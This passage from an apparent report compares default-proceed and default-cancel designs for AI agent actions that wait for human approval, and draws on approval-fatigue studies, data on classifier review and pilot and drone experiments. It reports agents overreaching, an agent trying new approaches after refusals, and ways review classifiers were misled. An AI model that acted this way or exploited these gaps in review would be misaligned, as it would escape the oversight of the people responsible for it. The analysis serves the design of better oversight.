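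    if the rules no longer allow the action:  state = BLOCKED
    else:
        carry out the saved action, labelled with request.id
        state = DONE
```

The two designs differ only in what `settle` does once the deadline has passed. The rest of each design guards against the same mistakes, but the consequences of those mistakes depend on the default.

### When conditions change during the hold

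At 19:00, while the email is waiting, a colleague orders the same part by phone. At 19:15 the finance department freezes the purchasing budget. A reviewer who approves the email at 19:30 may not know about either event, and if the email is sent by default at 20:00, nobody has reviewed it at all. The run function therefore checks the rules again just before it acts.

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, proposes a control layer between agents and their tools. Faramesh permits, denies or defers each action, and a deferred action waits for a person or some other signal. Faramesh adds every approval to its information about the current situation and evaluates the action again from the beginning instead of running it directly. A rule against spending during a budget freeze would therefore still stop an approved purchase. A permit can also have its own expiry time, after which the action needs another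 evaluation.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar check in PunkGo, a program that records agents' actions and limits what they may do. After an approval, PunkGo resubmits the original action and checks whether the agent is still active and still has permission. It attaches a marker that switches off the hold rule for that action, so the action doesn't return to the queue. A second marker stops PunkGo from charging the agent's budget twice.

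Both papers are design proposals without user studies. Fatmi ran synthetic requests on a single computer, where Faramesh rejected all 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated set of rules. Zhang measured the delay that the approval process adds in eight trials, excluding the time a person takes to decide. These tests are evidence that the programs follow their own rules, but a second evaluation can only catch changes that a rule covers. Neither system would detect the phone order unless someone had connected the system to the stock records and written a rule about duplicate purchases.

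PunkGo also has a more basic limitation, which is that it records actions but leaves the agent to carry them out. When an agent submits a command, it has to include the command's exit code and a fingerprint of its output, which exist only after the command has run. A hold therefore seems to delay the record of a command that has already run.

The second check matters more under default-proceed. An approved action can run as soon as the reviewer answers, perhaps ten minutes after the agent prepared it. An unreviewed action runs only after the full waiting period, so it relies on the oldest information. Extending the wait from two hours to sixteen gives the reviewer a better chance of seeing the email but also leaves sixteen hours for the stock level to change. Default-cancel avoids this problem because it never sends an unreviewed email.

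### Approvals that come late or twice

Suppose the reviewer sees the notification at 20:03 and approves the order. Under default-cancel, the request has already expired, so the system has to reject her approval and tell her, or she will believe she has ordered the parts. Under default-proceed, the email has already gone out, and her approval could send it again. A late refusal is a bigger problem under default-proceed, because she may think she has stopped an order that the supplier is already packing. She needs to be told immediately that the email went out, while a phone call can still help.

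A refusal can also arrive after the deadline but before the program has detected the timeout. The state machine accepts it, because the action hasn't run and the reviewer wants to stop it. Agno's timeout page describes what continue_run does to a pending request after the deadline, but not what happens if someone rejects the request between the deadline and that call. A developer who sets on_timeout to "approve" should test whether a late rejection works before relying on it.

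An approval can also be applied to the wrong request if the agent has asked twice. For example, the reviewer might click "approve" in the old notification after the request for 4,000 parts has expired and the agent has prepared a different order. Temporal gives each request its own identifier and accepts a decision only if it carries the identifier of the request now waiting, so her click can't release an order she hasn't seen.

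Repeated approvals are common. They happen when somebody double-clicks, two reviewers answer at once, or a program crashes and tries again. The standard defence is to make the instruction *idempotent*, which means that repeating it has no further effect. Setting an alarm for 7:00 is idempotent, but ordering 400 parts is not, because repeating the order brings 800. To make an order idempotent, the sender attaches a unique label called an *idempotency key*. If the receiver has already received that key, it returns the earlier result instead of placing the order again.

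Fatmi derives the label from the action. Faramesh puts each action into a standard form and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same whenever the content is the same. In one test, 64 parallel processes sent a million copies of a single request, and the action never ran a second time. The same check can block a legitimate repeat, because next week's order for 400 parts may be identical to this week's. Faramesh lets an organisation write rules that permit repeats, or the order could include a date. The state machine above uses the request's number as the label, so each answered request produces exactly one order, even if it is answered twice.

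Even a perfect label helps only if the receiving system checks it, and ordinary email doesn't guarantee that. If the purchasing program crashes after sending an order but before recording that it was sent, it can't determine whether to send the order again. Under default-proceed, this can happen when nobody is watching, and the first sign of trouble may be a second delivery.

(Where an action needs two people's approval, a double click could count as two approvals. Cloudflare avoids this by rejecting a second approval from the same user.)

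### Running the version the reviewer saw

An approval is of little use if the action changes after the reviewer reads it. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes business software that lets an agent identify people and places by description. For example, an agent can assign a repair ticket to "the morning shift manager" at the "downtown branch", and the software works out which employee and branch that means. If a request needs approval, the software saves a snapshot of its parameters before asking, and runs the request only after someone approves it. This paper, too, is a design proposal based on a working system with 85 tools. It does not study how people review requests.

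The snapshot has to contain the employee's name, not just the description. Otherwise a manager could approve a ticket for Ana on Monday evening, and the software could look up the morning shift again on Tuesday and assign the ticket to Ben. Pan and Hou's design also calls for a preview of what the action would change, where the reviewer could see Ana's name.

Cloudflare has a more elaborate method for agents that write and run small programs. When a program reaches a step that needs approval, Cloudflare records the step and its exact arguments and stops the program. After the approval, the program starts again from the beginning, but Cloudflare answers its earlier calls from a log of the first run, so it gets the same information and arrives at the same step. This protects the reviewer's decision, but it means the program uses old information. For example, if it read the stock level on Friday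 and the approval came on Monday, it still has Friday's figure.

A review of a draft may not cover the action that follows. In one of Agno's examples, a person has five minutes to review an email draft. If nobody responds, Agno accepts the draft automatically and passes it to a second agent to send. Even if the reviewer approves the text, the second agent could in principle change it or choose the wrong recipient. A hold placed directly before the sending call would let the reviewer check both the final text and the recipient.

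Under default-cancel, every action that runs depends on the snapshot, because a person approved it. Under default-proceed, many actions have no reviewed version to preserve. But some reviewers will read the email, find nothing wrong and let the deadline pass, as the design invites them to do. They have agreed to a particular text just as much as someone who clicks "approve". The factory can also use a saved copy to see exactly what went out if it has to undo an order in the morning.

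### What the agent does after its request expires

The agent needs to be notified when a request expires. Otherwise, it may send a second email under default-proceed after the first has already gone out, or tell the production manager under default-cancel that the parts are on their way when its email was never sent.

An agent that does learn of the lapse can still cause trouble by asking again, and again after that. A sample program for Microsoft's Agent Framework, from September 2026, limits this in several ways. The user tells the agent to buy ten shares of Microsoft in a simulated trade, and the program asks for approval and waits five seconds. If the user types nothing, or something other than yes or no, it asks again, up to five times. After 25 seconds of silence it refuses the trade. (The times are short because the program is for live demonstrations.)

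The refusal then applies to every later request until the user gives the agent a new instruction, and a separate limit caps how many rounds of requests the agent can make. These limits are set in the surrounding program, not in the model's instructions, so nothing the model writes can bypass them. The drawback is that if the user is away during the first request, the program also refuses later requests that the user hasn't seen.

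The sample also sends the model a reason, with one message for a typed "no" and another for five unanswered attempts, so the model's reply to the user can include which happened. Cursor's agents did not receive this distinction, according to the bug report.

PunkGo limits repeated requests by deducting from the budget of "energy" that an agent uses to act. A refused or expired request uses 20% of the energy the action would have used. In Zhang's test, an agent with a budget of 1,000 units lost 3 units when a held 15-unit action was refused. At that rate, an agent could let about 330 requests expire before the budget stopped it. The deductions would eventually stop a runaway agent, but its reviewer would be overwhelmed long before then. They also penalise an agent whose valid request expires because the reviewer is away.

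### What happens to the agent's other work

Agno uses *blocking* holds, which stop the agent until the request is settled. It can't pause one branch of a workflow while others run in parallel. PunkGo uses *non-blocking* holds, which stop only the held action, so the agent can continue with actions that don't need approval.

Suppose an overnight job contains ten held actions, each with a two-hour wait and nobody to answer. If each hold blocks the job, the waits add 20 hours under both default-proceed, which runs all ten actions, and Agno's "skip", which runs none. "Cancel" ends the job after the first two-hour wait. These delays are a good reason to refuse at once when the user is known to be away, as Claude Code's newer setting does. Non-blocking holds can overlap, so if the agent prepares all ten actions at the start, the waits take two hours in total under either default.

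The agent may then build on an action that never happens. While the order for parts is waiting, it could book a delivery slot and rearrange next week's production. Under default-proceed, those plans fail only if a reviewer refuses the order or a later check blocks it, while under default-cancel they fail whenever nobody reviews the order, which was 90% of the time in the worked example above. An agent with default-cancel should continue only with work that doesn't depend on the held action, and wait to book the delivery until the order has gone out.

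## How people stop reading approval requests

A program can check that an approval arrived in time and belongs to the right request, but not whether the reviewer read the request before approving it. A reviewer who never opens the queue lowers the review rate. One who approves everything without reading, or who reads a request carefully but doesn't see what is wrong with it, lowers the detection rate. A remedy for one of these failures may not fix another. A louder notification may bring an absent reviewer to the queue, but it won't help someone who can't tell what a command does.

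### Alerts that nobody opened

Some of the best evidence on unread queues comes from hospitals. In the US Department of Veterans Affairs' electronic records system, a radiologist who finds something abnormal on a scan can alert the doctor who ordered the scan. The alert stays active in the doctor's inbox for two weeks, among many other notifications. In 2009, Singh, Thomas and colleagues reported in *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* that after two weeks, nobody had opened 217 of the 1,196 alerts (18.1%) they studied at a Houston clinic and its five satellites.

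The researchers then looked for a response in the patients' records and phoned the doctors when they found none. Four weeks after the alert, 92 results (7.7%) still had no follow-up. That is well below 18.1% because doctors sometimes learned of a result another way, such as by reading the report during a patient's visit. Of the 92 results, 11 led to a new diagnosis of cancer.

Opening the alert made little difference. Doctors failed to follow up in time on 7.3% of the opened alerts and 9.7% of the unopened ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Somebody had opened the alert in about 71 of the 92 failures. A developer who logs only whether a reviewer opened each request would miss failures like these.

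In the same study, when the system alerted two people instead of one, the odds that nobody opened the alert roughly doubled, as did the odds that nobody followed it up. Singh and colleagues suggest that each recipient may have assumed the other was dealing with it, and seven of the doctors they phoned volunteered that someone else was responsible. The handover between doctors may also have contributed, because the system sent a second alert only when somebody other than the patient's regular doctor had ordered the test. If the purchasing system escalates an email to the night manager, it should probably make him solely responsible for it instead of copying him in.

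For a 2013 survey, Singh and another group of colleagues invited 5,001 Veterans Affairs practitioners to take part (I.M. Matters, 2013). The average respondent received 63 alerts a day (AHRQ PSNet, *Information overload and missed test results in electronic health record–based settings*, 2014). Of the nearly 2,600 who responded, 70% received more alerts than they could effectively manage, and 30% had missed test results, which delayed care (*The Impact of Visualization Dashboards on Quality of Care and Clinician Satisfaction*). These figures are the practitioners' own estimates, and those with overflowing inboxes may have been more likely to respond.

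*Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* describes individual cases of missed test results. One clinician processed several test results at once, missed a positive stool test and never ordered the colonoscopy that should have followed. Another was on maternity leave when a patient's biopsy results arrived, and nobody was covering her inbox. A third was covering for a colleague, received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result.

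A clinical inbox is fairly similar to a pending queue, since requests pile up while the reviewer does other work. But all 1,196 alerts reported something abnormal, so they are comparable to the harmful actions in a queue rather than the whole queue. The doctors also had a professional duty to respond and two weeks to do it. A developer who holds actions for two hours is unlikely to see people open 82% of them.

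### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Users of coding agents are more often at their desks when a request arrives, and they approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August 2026. It interprets this high rate as a sign that many users click without reviewing each command.

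People may well stop reading approval requests, but a high approval rate is weak evidence that they have. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, only one percentage point less than a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. A user who approves 97% is refusing more requests than the perfect reviewer would.

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired of approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of OpenAI's Codex in which a second agent, instead of the user, decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed review. The second agent approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the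 user after the other three.

If the automated reviewer was mostly right, the snapshot suggests that ordinary coding work can produce a queue in which about 99% of requests should be approved. OpenAI cautions that the ratios vary with the use and the settings. The snapshot is not evidence about human attention, because no person made any of those 720 decisions.

Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they clearly don't approve whatever appears on the screen. Closer reading can't explain the whole gap, though, because a plan is more likely than a routine command to differ from what the user wanted, and rejecting it may simply be how the user asks for changes.

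Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. A developer who inspects every deletion but approves file reads without looking closely would count toward the 61%. But careful code review doesn't protect against a careless approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

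Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps people who use agents most also hear about more incidents. Either way, the result gives little reason to expect awareness alone to make people read requests more carefully.

### Users who turn the prompts off

Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its staff who use Codex allowed every command that begins with "python".

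Claude Code users also turn on full automatic approval more often as they gain experience, starting from about 20% of sessions among new users, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's research on agent autonomy. *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of that research, reports that interruptions rise too, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. Some of the rise in automatic approval may just come from people changing a default setting that never suited them.

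Someone watching an agent can reasonably supervise it by interrupting it, but that would not have helped the purchasing manager, who had already gone home.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Researchers can measure a detection rate by planting a request they know is harmful. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a detection rate of 13.6%.

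Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would explain that decline, but it can't easily explain why testers let through about 83% of the commands when they had seen few prompts. They may have picked up the habit of approving requests in their normal work, or not cared much about a computer that wasn't theirs.

Developers with their own files at risk might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic published the result to support making automated review the default, so independent replication would be valuable.

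### Seventy warnings in three weeks

*Habituation* means responding less to a signal as it is repeated. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues ran two experiments on it. In one, they scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements while showing them computer warnings over five days. Attention fell as the warnings were repeated and partly recovered overnight.

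The other experiment measured what students did on their own Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, they installed and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and had tested them on those four.

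At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%. They knew which permissions to refuse, so an inability to judge the requests can't explain the drop. The drop also took very few warnings. The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of about 71 each, or roughly five per weekday, while Anthropic says Claude Code users face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

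(Habituation isn't the only possible explanation. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so a student who ignored a warning suffered no harm and may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. But a second group had the same harmless experience with warnings that kept changing their appearance, and they still refused 76% of the risky apps at the end.)

These warnings were repetitive, like an agent's permission prompts, but the students saw them one at a time instead of in a queue, and each was about an installation they had started themselves. More than a third of the warnings listed a risky permission, compared with 1% of held actions in the worked example. Staying alert is probably harder when 99 requests in 100 are fine.

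### Requests that people read but can't judge

When a coding agent asks to run "python3 setup.py", a common command for installing software, the reviewer can't tell from the command what she is approving, because it runs whatever is inside the file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this example in an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a real decision, so at least six involved both. Since people mostly write such reports after something has gone wrong, the numbers don't show how often either problem occurs.

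Clear wording doesn't always stop people from approving actions they should deny. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people, who had to allow or deny every action, blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones.

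Their decisions varied a lot by action. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, since the whole session took about eleven minutes. Some participants may have liked the idea of the assistant calling the airport. The 59.6% therefore probably understates how well people block actions they would object to, though it's harder to see why a third of the group would want the timesheet deleted.

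A reviewer may also have trouble seeing a pattern across several requests. One software practitioner interviewed for the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, but the agent then tried another approach. The practitioner could no longer tell whether the agent respected the limit those refusals were meant to set.

### The cost of approving almost everything

These failures can remove most of the benefit of cancelling by default. The earlier worked example assumed that 1% of held actions were harmful, that a harmful action cost $5,000, and that a good action that lapsed cost $5. The expected loss per action was $47 when actions proceeded by default and about $6.46 when they were cancelled by default.

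Now suppose that people get tired of lapsed work under default-cancel and start approving almost everything. They answer 95% of requests instead of 10% (r = 0.95), but catch only 10% of the harmful ones they see instead of 60% (d = 0.10). The expected loss is

bLr(1 − d) + (1 − b)C(1 − r) = $42.75 + $0.25 = $43.

In a queue of 10,000 actions, 100 are harmful. Five of those expire unanswered and are cancelled, people reject nine or ten, and they approve the other 85 or so. The system still cancels every unanswered request, but so few now go unanswered that the loss is close to the $47 under default-proceed.

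The 10% is an assumption, but Anthropic's testers did about as badly. Putting their detection rates into the formula gives these losses:

| Detection rate under default-cancel | Expected loss per held action |
|---|---|
| 17% (testers early in a session) | $39.67 |
| 10% (the assumption above) | $43.00 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | $45.37 |
| 0% (nobody reads anything) | $47.75 |

Once the detection rate drops below about 1.6%, default-cancel costs more than default-proceed with a few attentive reviewers, which costs $47. The formula also leaves out the reviewers' time, which comes to about 53 hours for 9,500 requests at 20 seconds each.

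If people behaved equally badly under default-proceed, it would cost $45.25 per action. In such a queue, improving reviewers' decisions would save far more than changing the default. Raising the detection rate from 10% to 60% under default-cancel would save almost $24 per action, while changing the default would save only $2.25.

### Asking less often

An obvious remedy is to send people fewer requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that refuses forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. This is sensible, but it depends on good rules. The users who allowed every Python command also reduced their prompts, but their rule could let harmful commands run without review.

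Yan tested whether ordinary users could write such rules. A second group of 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but after statistical adjustment this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the excessive behaviour than the group that answered every prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Yan can't say for certain why, but people may have felt they had already dealt with safety by writing the rules.

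Eighteen prompts may be too few to show the benefit of asking less often. The detection rate among Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5%, which suggests that shorter sessions help, but even 17% is poor.

A system can also ask for one decision about a whole plan, as Devin does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) includes this among its approval designs, and the 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people do consider the plans they are shown. But a plan to "remove the old test records" may look fine while the command that carries it out also deletes the customers' records.

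### Making each request clearer

Requests could show what an action would do instead of the command. For "python3 setup.py", the request might list the files that would change. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action, and that they add stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when it is hard to reverse. Plain language alone may not help much, given the approvals in Yan's study.

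The evidence is better for changing how a request looks. After three weeks of the phone experiment, students refused 76% of risky apps when the design varied, compared with 55% when it didn't, even though the permissions were worded no more clearly. The changes included animations and different layouts, and the researchers introduced new versions every four days. The novelty might wear off quickly in a product that sends hundreds of prompts a day, so it would make sense to reserve unusual designs for the riskiest requests.

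### Automated review first

A program can review requests before a person does. Of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers saw, auto mode's classifier blocked 89%, while the testers refused 13.6%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. It allowed 116, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. Having similarly attentive people check everything the classifier allows would add very little.

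Other tests gave broadly similar figures. In Anthropic's earlier trial, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic conceded that switching to it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overreached, but Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead it into approving commands and warn against treating it as a guarantee. Willison, an independent commentator, accepts that auto mode is better than constant confirmation but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

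Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users choose their mode and may choose differently for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

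Out of 10,000 actions in the worked example, a classifier that stops 89% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of good ones would let 11 harmful actions through and block about 40 good ones. If the system runs everything the classifier passes and drops everything it blocks, the expected loss is about $5.52 per action, or about $8.52 with the 17% miss rate. Both are far below the $43 loss when people approve almost everything.

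The blocked actions could instead go to a person, as three of the seven did in OpenAI's snapshot. The queue would then hold about 129 requests instead of 10,000, and about seven in ten would be harmful. The break-even rule strongly favours default-cancel for that queue, because cancelling is cheaper whenever a harmful action costs more than about $2.25. A reviewer would also find problems often enough to have a reason to keep reading.

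But a shorter queue doesn't guarantee good decisions. In a third version of Yan's experiment, a model handled the safer actions and passed 10 of the 18 to the participants, including all seven excessive ones. The participants approved the excessive actions 46% of the time.

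## Consent against veto in experiments with pilots and drone operators

The people in Anthropic's and Yan's tests had to approve an action before the agent could take it, so the results don't show whether they would have caught more or fewer bad actions if each action had gone ahead unless they objected. Researchers who study pilots and drone operators have compared these two arrangements, using the terms mentioned earlier in connection with the Patriot's two modes. Under *management by consent*, the operator must approve an action before it goes ahead. Under *management by exception*, when the operator has a fixed time to object, the action goes ahead unless they do.

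The operators in these experiments sat at a control station for the whole session, so the review rate was close to 100%. At 100%, the formula gives the same expected loss for both designs if the detection rate is the same. If one design still does better in the laboratory, it is probably because people using it notice more problems, work faster or have more attention to spare.

### Approval and veto with up to four drones

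In a 2002 experiment, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had operators find and destroy targets with one, two or four simulated drones. They compared manual control, a decision aid that acted only if the operator approved, and an aid that acted unless the operator overruled it. They also varied how often the aid was right.

*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a US Army review of this research, reports that operators did best when the aid needed their approval. They destroyed the most targets per missile fired, and their drones took the least damage. They were also the most aware of the situation, followed by operators under manual control, while those whose aid proceeded by default were the least aware. Awareness fell in all three conditions as the number of drones grew, most steeply under manual control. Having to approve each proposal seems to have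 kept operators involved without overloading them.

When the aid was right 95% of the time, operators who had to approve its proposals reported a higher workload than those under default-proceed, because they double-checked the proposals. With complex tasks, operators tended to prefer default-proceed even though they performed worse with it.

Lower workload is therefore not clearly an advantage. Somebody has to look at all twenty proposals to find the one bad one, and default-proceed probably reduced these operators' workload partly because they looked at fewer proposals. The purchasing manager would also report a light workload on evenings when she never opened the queue.

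Ruff and colleagues compared the designs again in 2004, with two or four drones. One aid proposed new routes and target identifications and waited for approval. The other carried out its proposals after a fixed time unless the operator overruled them. This time, waiting for approval had no significant advantage in performance. However, operators rarely used either aid, even when they were short of time, so the experiment provides little evidence about which default works better. It weakens the earlier result but doesn't overturn it.

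The researchers had expected default-proceed to reduce workload when time was short. Instead, as time pressure increased, operators' workload rose under default-proceed and stayed about level under affirmative release. Perhaps each waiting period gave operators another deadline to watch, since a busy operator can put off a proposal that needs approval but not one that is about to run by itself.

### What 30 Boeing 757 pilots let through

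Requiring consent ensures that somebody answers before the machine acts, but the answer can still be wrong. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The pilots could refuse actions proposed by the aircraft's automated systems. Each descent contained a different conflict for the pilot to catch.

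Pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. How often they missed it depended on the type of conflict. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, explain that in a *goal conflict*, the clearance itself is wrong. For example, it might break another restriction on the flight, or tell the pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an *implementation conflict*, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in a way the pilot doesn't want. The 757 pilots were particularly poor at catching implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than expected.

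Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why extra actions are easy to miss. Pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all their instruments. They check the readings that would confirm the system is doing what they expect. In some aircraft, for example, changing the landing runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits for the descent. A pilot who checks that the new runway is there may have no reason to check the altitudes.

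The purchasing manager could make the same mistake with an email that orders the right 400 parts but also asks the supplier to repeat the order every month. She checks the part number and quantity, finds both correct and approves the email. Yan's participants often approved extra actions like this too.

Olson and Sarter attribute the pilots' failures to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Feedback can be poor even when the information is available. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A request that lists everything an action will change could have the same problem. Marking the changes that the user didn't ask for would help.

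Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation both contributed to poor detection. A pilot who trusts the controller would plausibly question a clearance less. The effect of distrusting automation is harder to explain, because Ruff's operators responded to an unreliable aid by double-checking it, which ought to improve detection. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and are worse at predicting what it will do. If so, telling reviewers to be suspicious of an agent won't help much unless they also know how it tends to go wrong.

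None of this supports proceeding by default, because a pilot who misses the deleted altitude limits when asked for approval is unlikely to notice them without being asked.

### What people miss when they only monitor

Proceeding by default relies on the reviewer to notice a problem and step in when no response is required. Chen and colleagues describe two studies in which pilots did this badly. Muthard and Wickens planted changes that should have led pilots to revise their flight plans, and the pilots detected about 30% of them. In a study by Mumaw and colleagues, pilots detected only one of 32 unexpected changes in the mode of an automated system. Neither study compared the two defaults, and 32 changes is a small sample, but the pilots were trained and had the relevant instruments in front of them.

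According to Olson, automation has changed the kind of error pilots make. They take fewer wrong actions because the machine handles the controls, but they more often fail to act when they should. Under default-proceed, failing to act lets a harmful action run.

Long experience of monitoring may not help people catch errors. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues also review, about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Participants with the most automation also did worse when they had to return to manual work. A manager who has let an agent order parts for a year may no longer remember what a normal order looks like, and she could miss more bad orders even if she reads every email.

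Even a reviewer who notices a problem has to know how to stop it. In 1994, the copilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally switched on a mode that set the autopilot to climb while the crew were trying to land. The pilots couldn't work out the cause, and the autopilot's design didn't let them override it by pushing against the controls. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. An agent's reviewer has a simpler task if the request has a working "refuse" button, but pressing it may not help if the agent has already started a second action that does the same thing.

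### Thirty seconds to stop a drone from firing

Proceeding by default did better in an experiment that Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan described in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005). Twelve people, most of them air force officers or trainees, each supervised four simulated drones through two half-hour missions. They had to destroy targets on schedule, keep the drones out of danger and adapt when orders changed, which happened seven times in one mission and 13 times in the other.

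Mitchell and colleagues assigned three people to each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons. The operator could veto the action using a countdown box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. At the other three levels, operators gave every arming and firing command, with varying help in planning the schedule.

The drones spent less time waiting for attention under default-proceed than under manual control, and probably less than at the other two levels. In the busier mission, default-proceed also produced better overall scores than the level where the computer recommended schedule changes. At that level the computer never asked for permission to fire, so it's a poor match for management by consent, although Chen and colleagues treat it as the closest one. Operators at that level did badly largely because they kept trying to perfect the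 whole schedule while the drones needed attention.

Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale (approval) because they considered it similar to level 6 (veto), so their experiment can't settle the choice between the two. But if nobody answers a request, the drone fires at level 6 and not at level 5.

Operators under default-proceed also scored higher for awareness of the current situation, which seems to contradict Ruff's 2002 result. But the score depended partly on how long drones sat idle at targets because the operator had lost track of them. A computer that fires by itself prevents much of that idling, so operators could score higher without understanding the situation any better.

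The veto didn't free up much attention either. Mitchell and colleagues measured spare mental capacity by how quickly operators answered questions on the screen. Operators under default-proceed had no more spare capacity than those under manual control, even though the computer did all their arming and firing. The researchers think these operators had to work harder to keep track of actions they weren't carrying out.

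The most serious mistake in the experiment was attacking a target that headquarters had removed from the orders. A red message and a sound alerted the operator to the change. Under default-proceed, the operator then had to change the plan or veto the attack in time. The same problem arises when a purchasing email becomes out of date because a colleague orders the part by phone, but in the experiment the operator received a warning.

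Mitchell and colleagues' data don't support the claim in their summary that default-proceed led to more attacks on removed targets, or the similar claim that Chen and colleagues make about what appears to be the same experiment. The twelve operators had nominally 60 opportunities to make this mistake and made it eight times. Manual operators did about as badly as those with the veto, and if all four levels were equally safe, differences this large would arise by chance nearly nine times in ten. With three people at each level, the experiment was too small to show whether the veto was dangerous or safe.

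Drones waited mostly because the operator hadn't realised they needed help. This accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter mission and 72% in the busier one. At other times, the operator was already dealing with the drone or was busy with another one. The operators had at least 90 minutes of training and nothing else to do, so an agent's user who glances at a queue between meetings is likely to take longer.

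### When a veto makes sense

In a 1998 survey by Olson and Sarter, which Chen and colleagues summarise, most airline pilots preferred to approve the automation's actions under normal circumstances because it gave them more control. They preferred a veto when they were short of time or had a heavy workload, and when a task was highly complex or not very critical.

Preferring a veto for a task of low criticality fits the break-even rule, because a mistake there does little harm. The choice is harder under time pressure, when pilots most want the automation to go ahead, because that is also when the 757 pilots were worst at catching conflicts. A pilot's wish to be asked less often isn't evidence that the automation is reliable. Proceeding by default may still be right if the automation is reliable and a delay would do serious harm, as with an incoming missile.

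Requiring a person to approve each action also limits how much work one person can supervise. Miller modelled an operator whose only job was to authorise weapon releases for targets that drones had found. At the expected number of targets, 13 drones were enough to overload the operator. Trouvain and Wolf tested a similar bottleneck with robots that travelled to sites and waited there for a person to carry out an inspection. When the number of robots rose from two to four, people completed more inspections, but the average wait more than doubled. Increasing the number from four to eight produced no further improvement.

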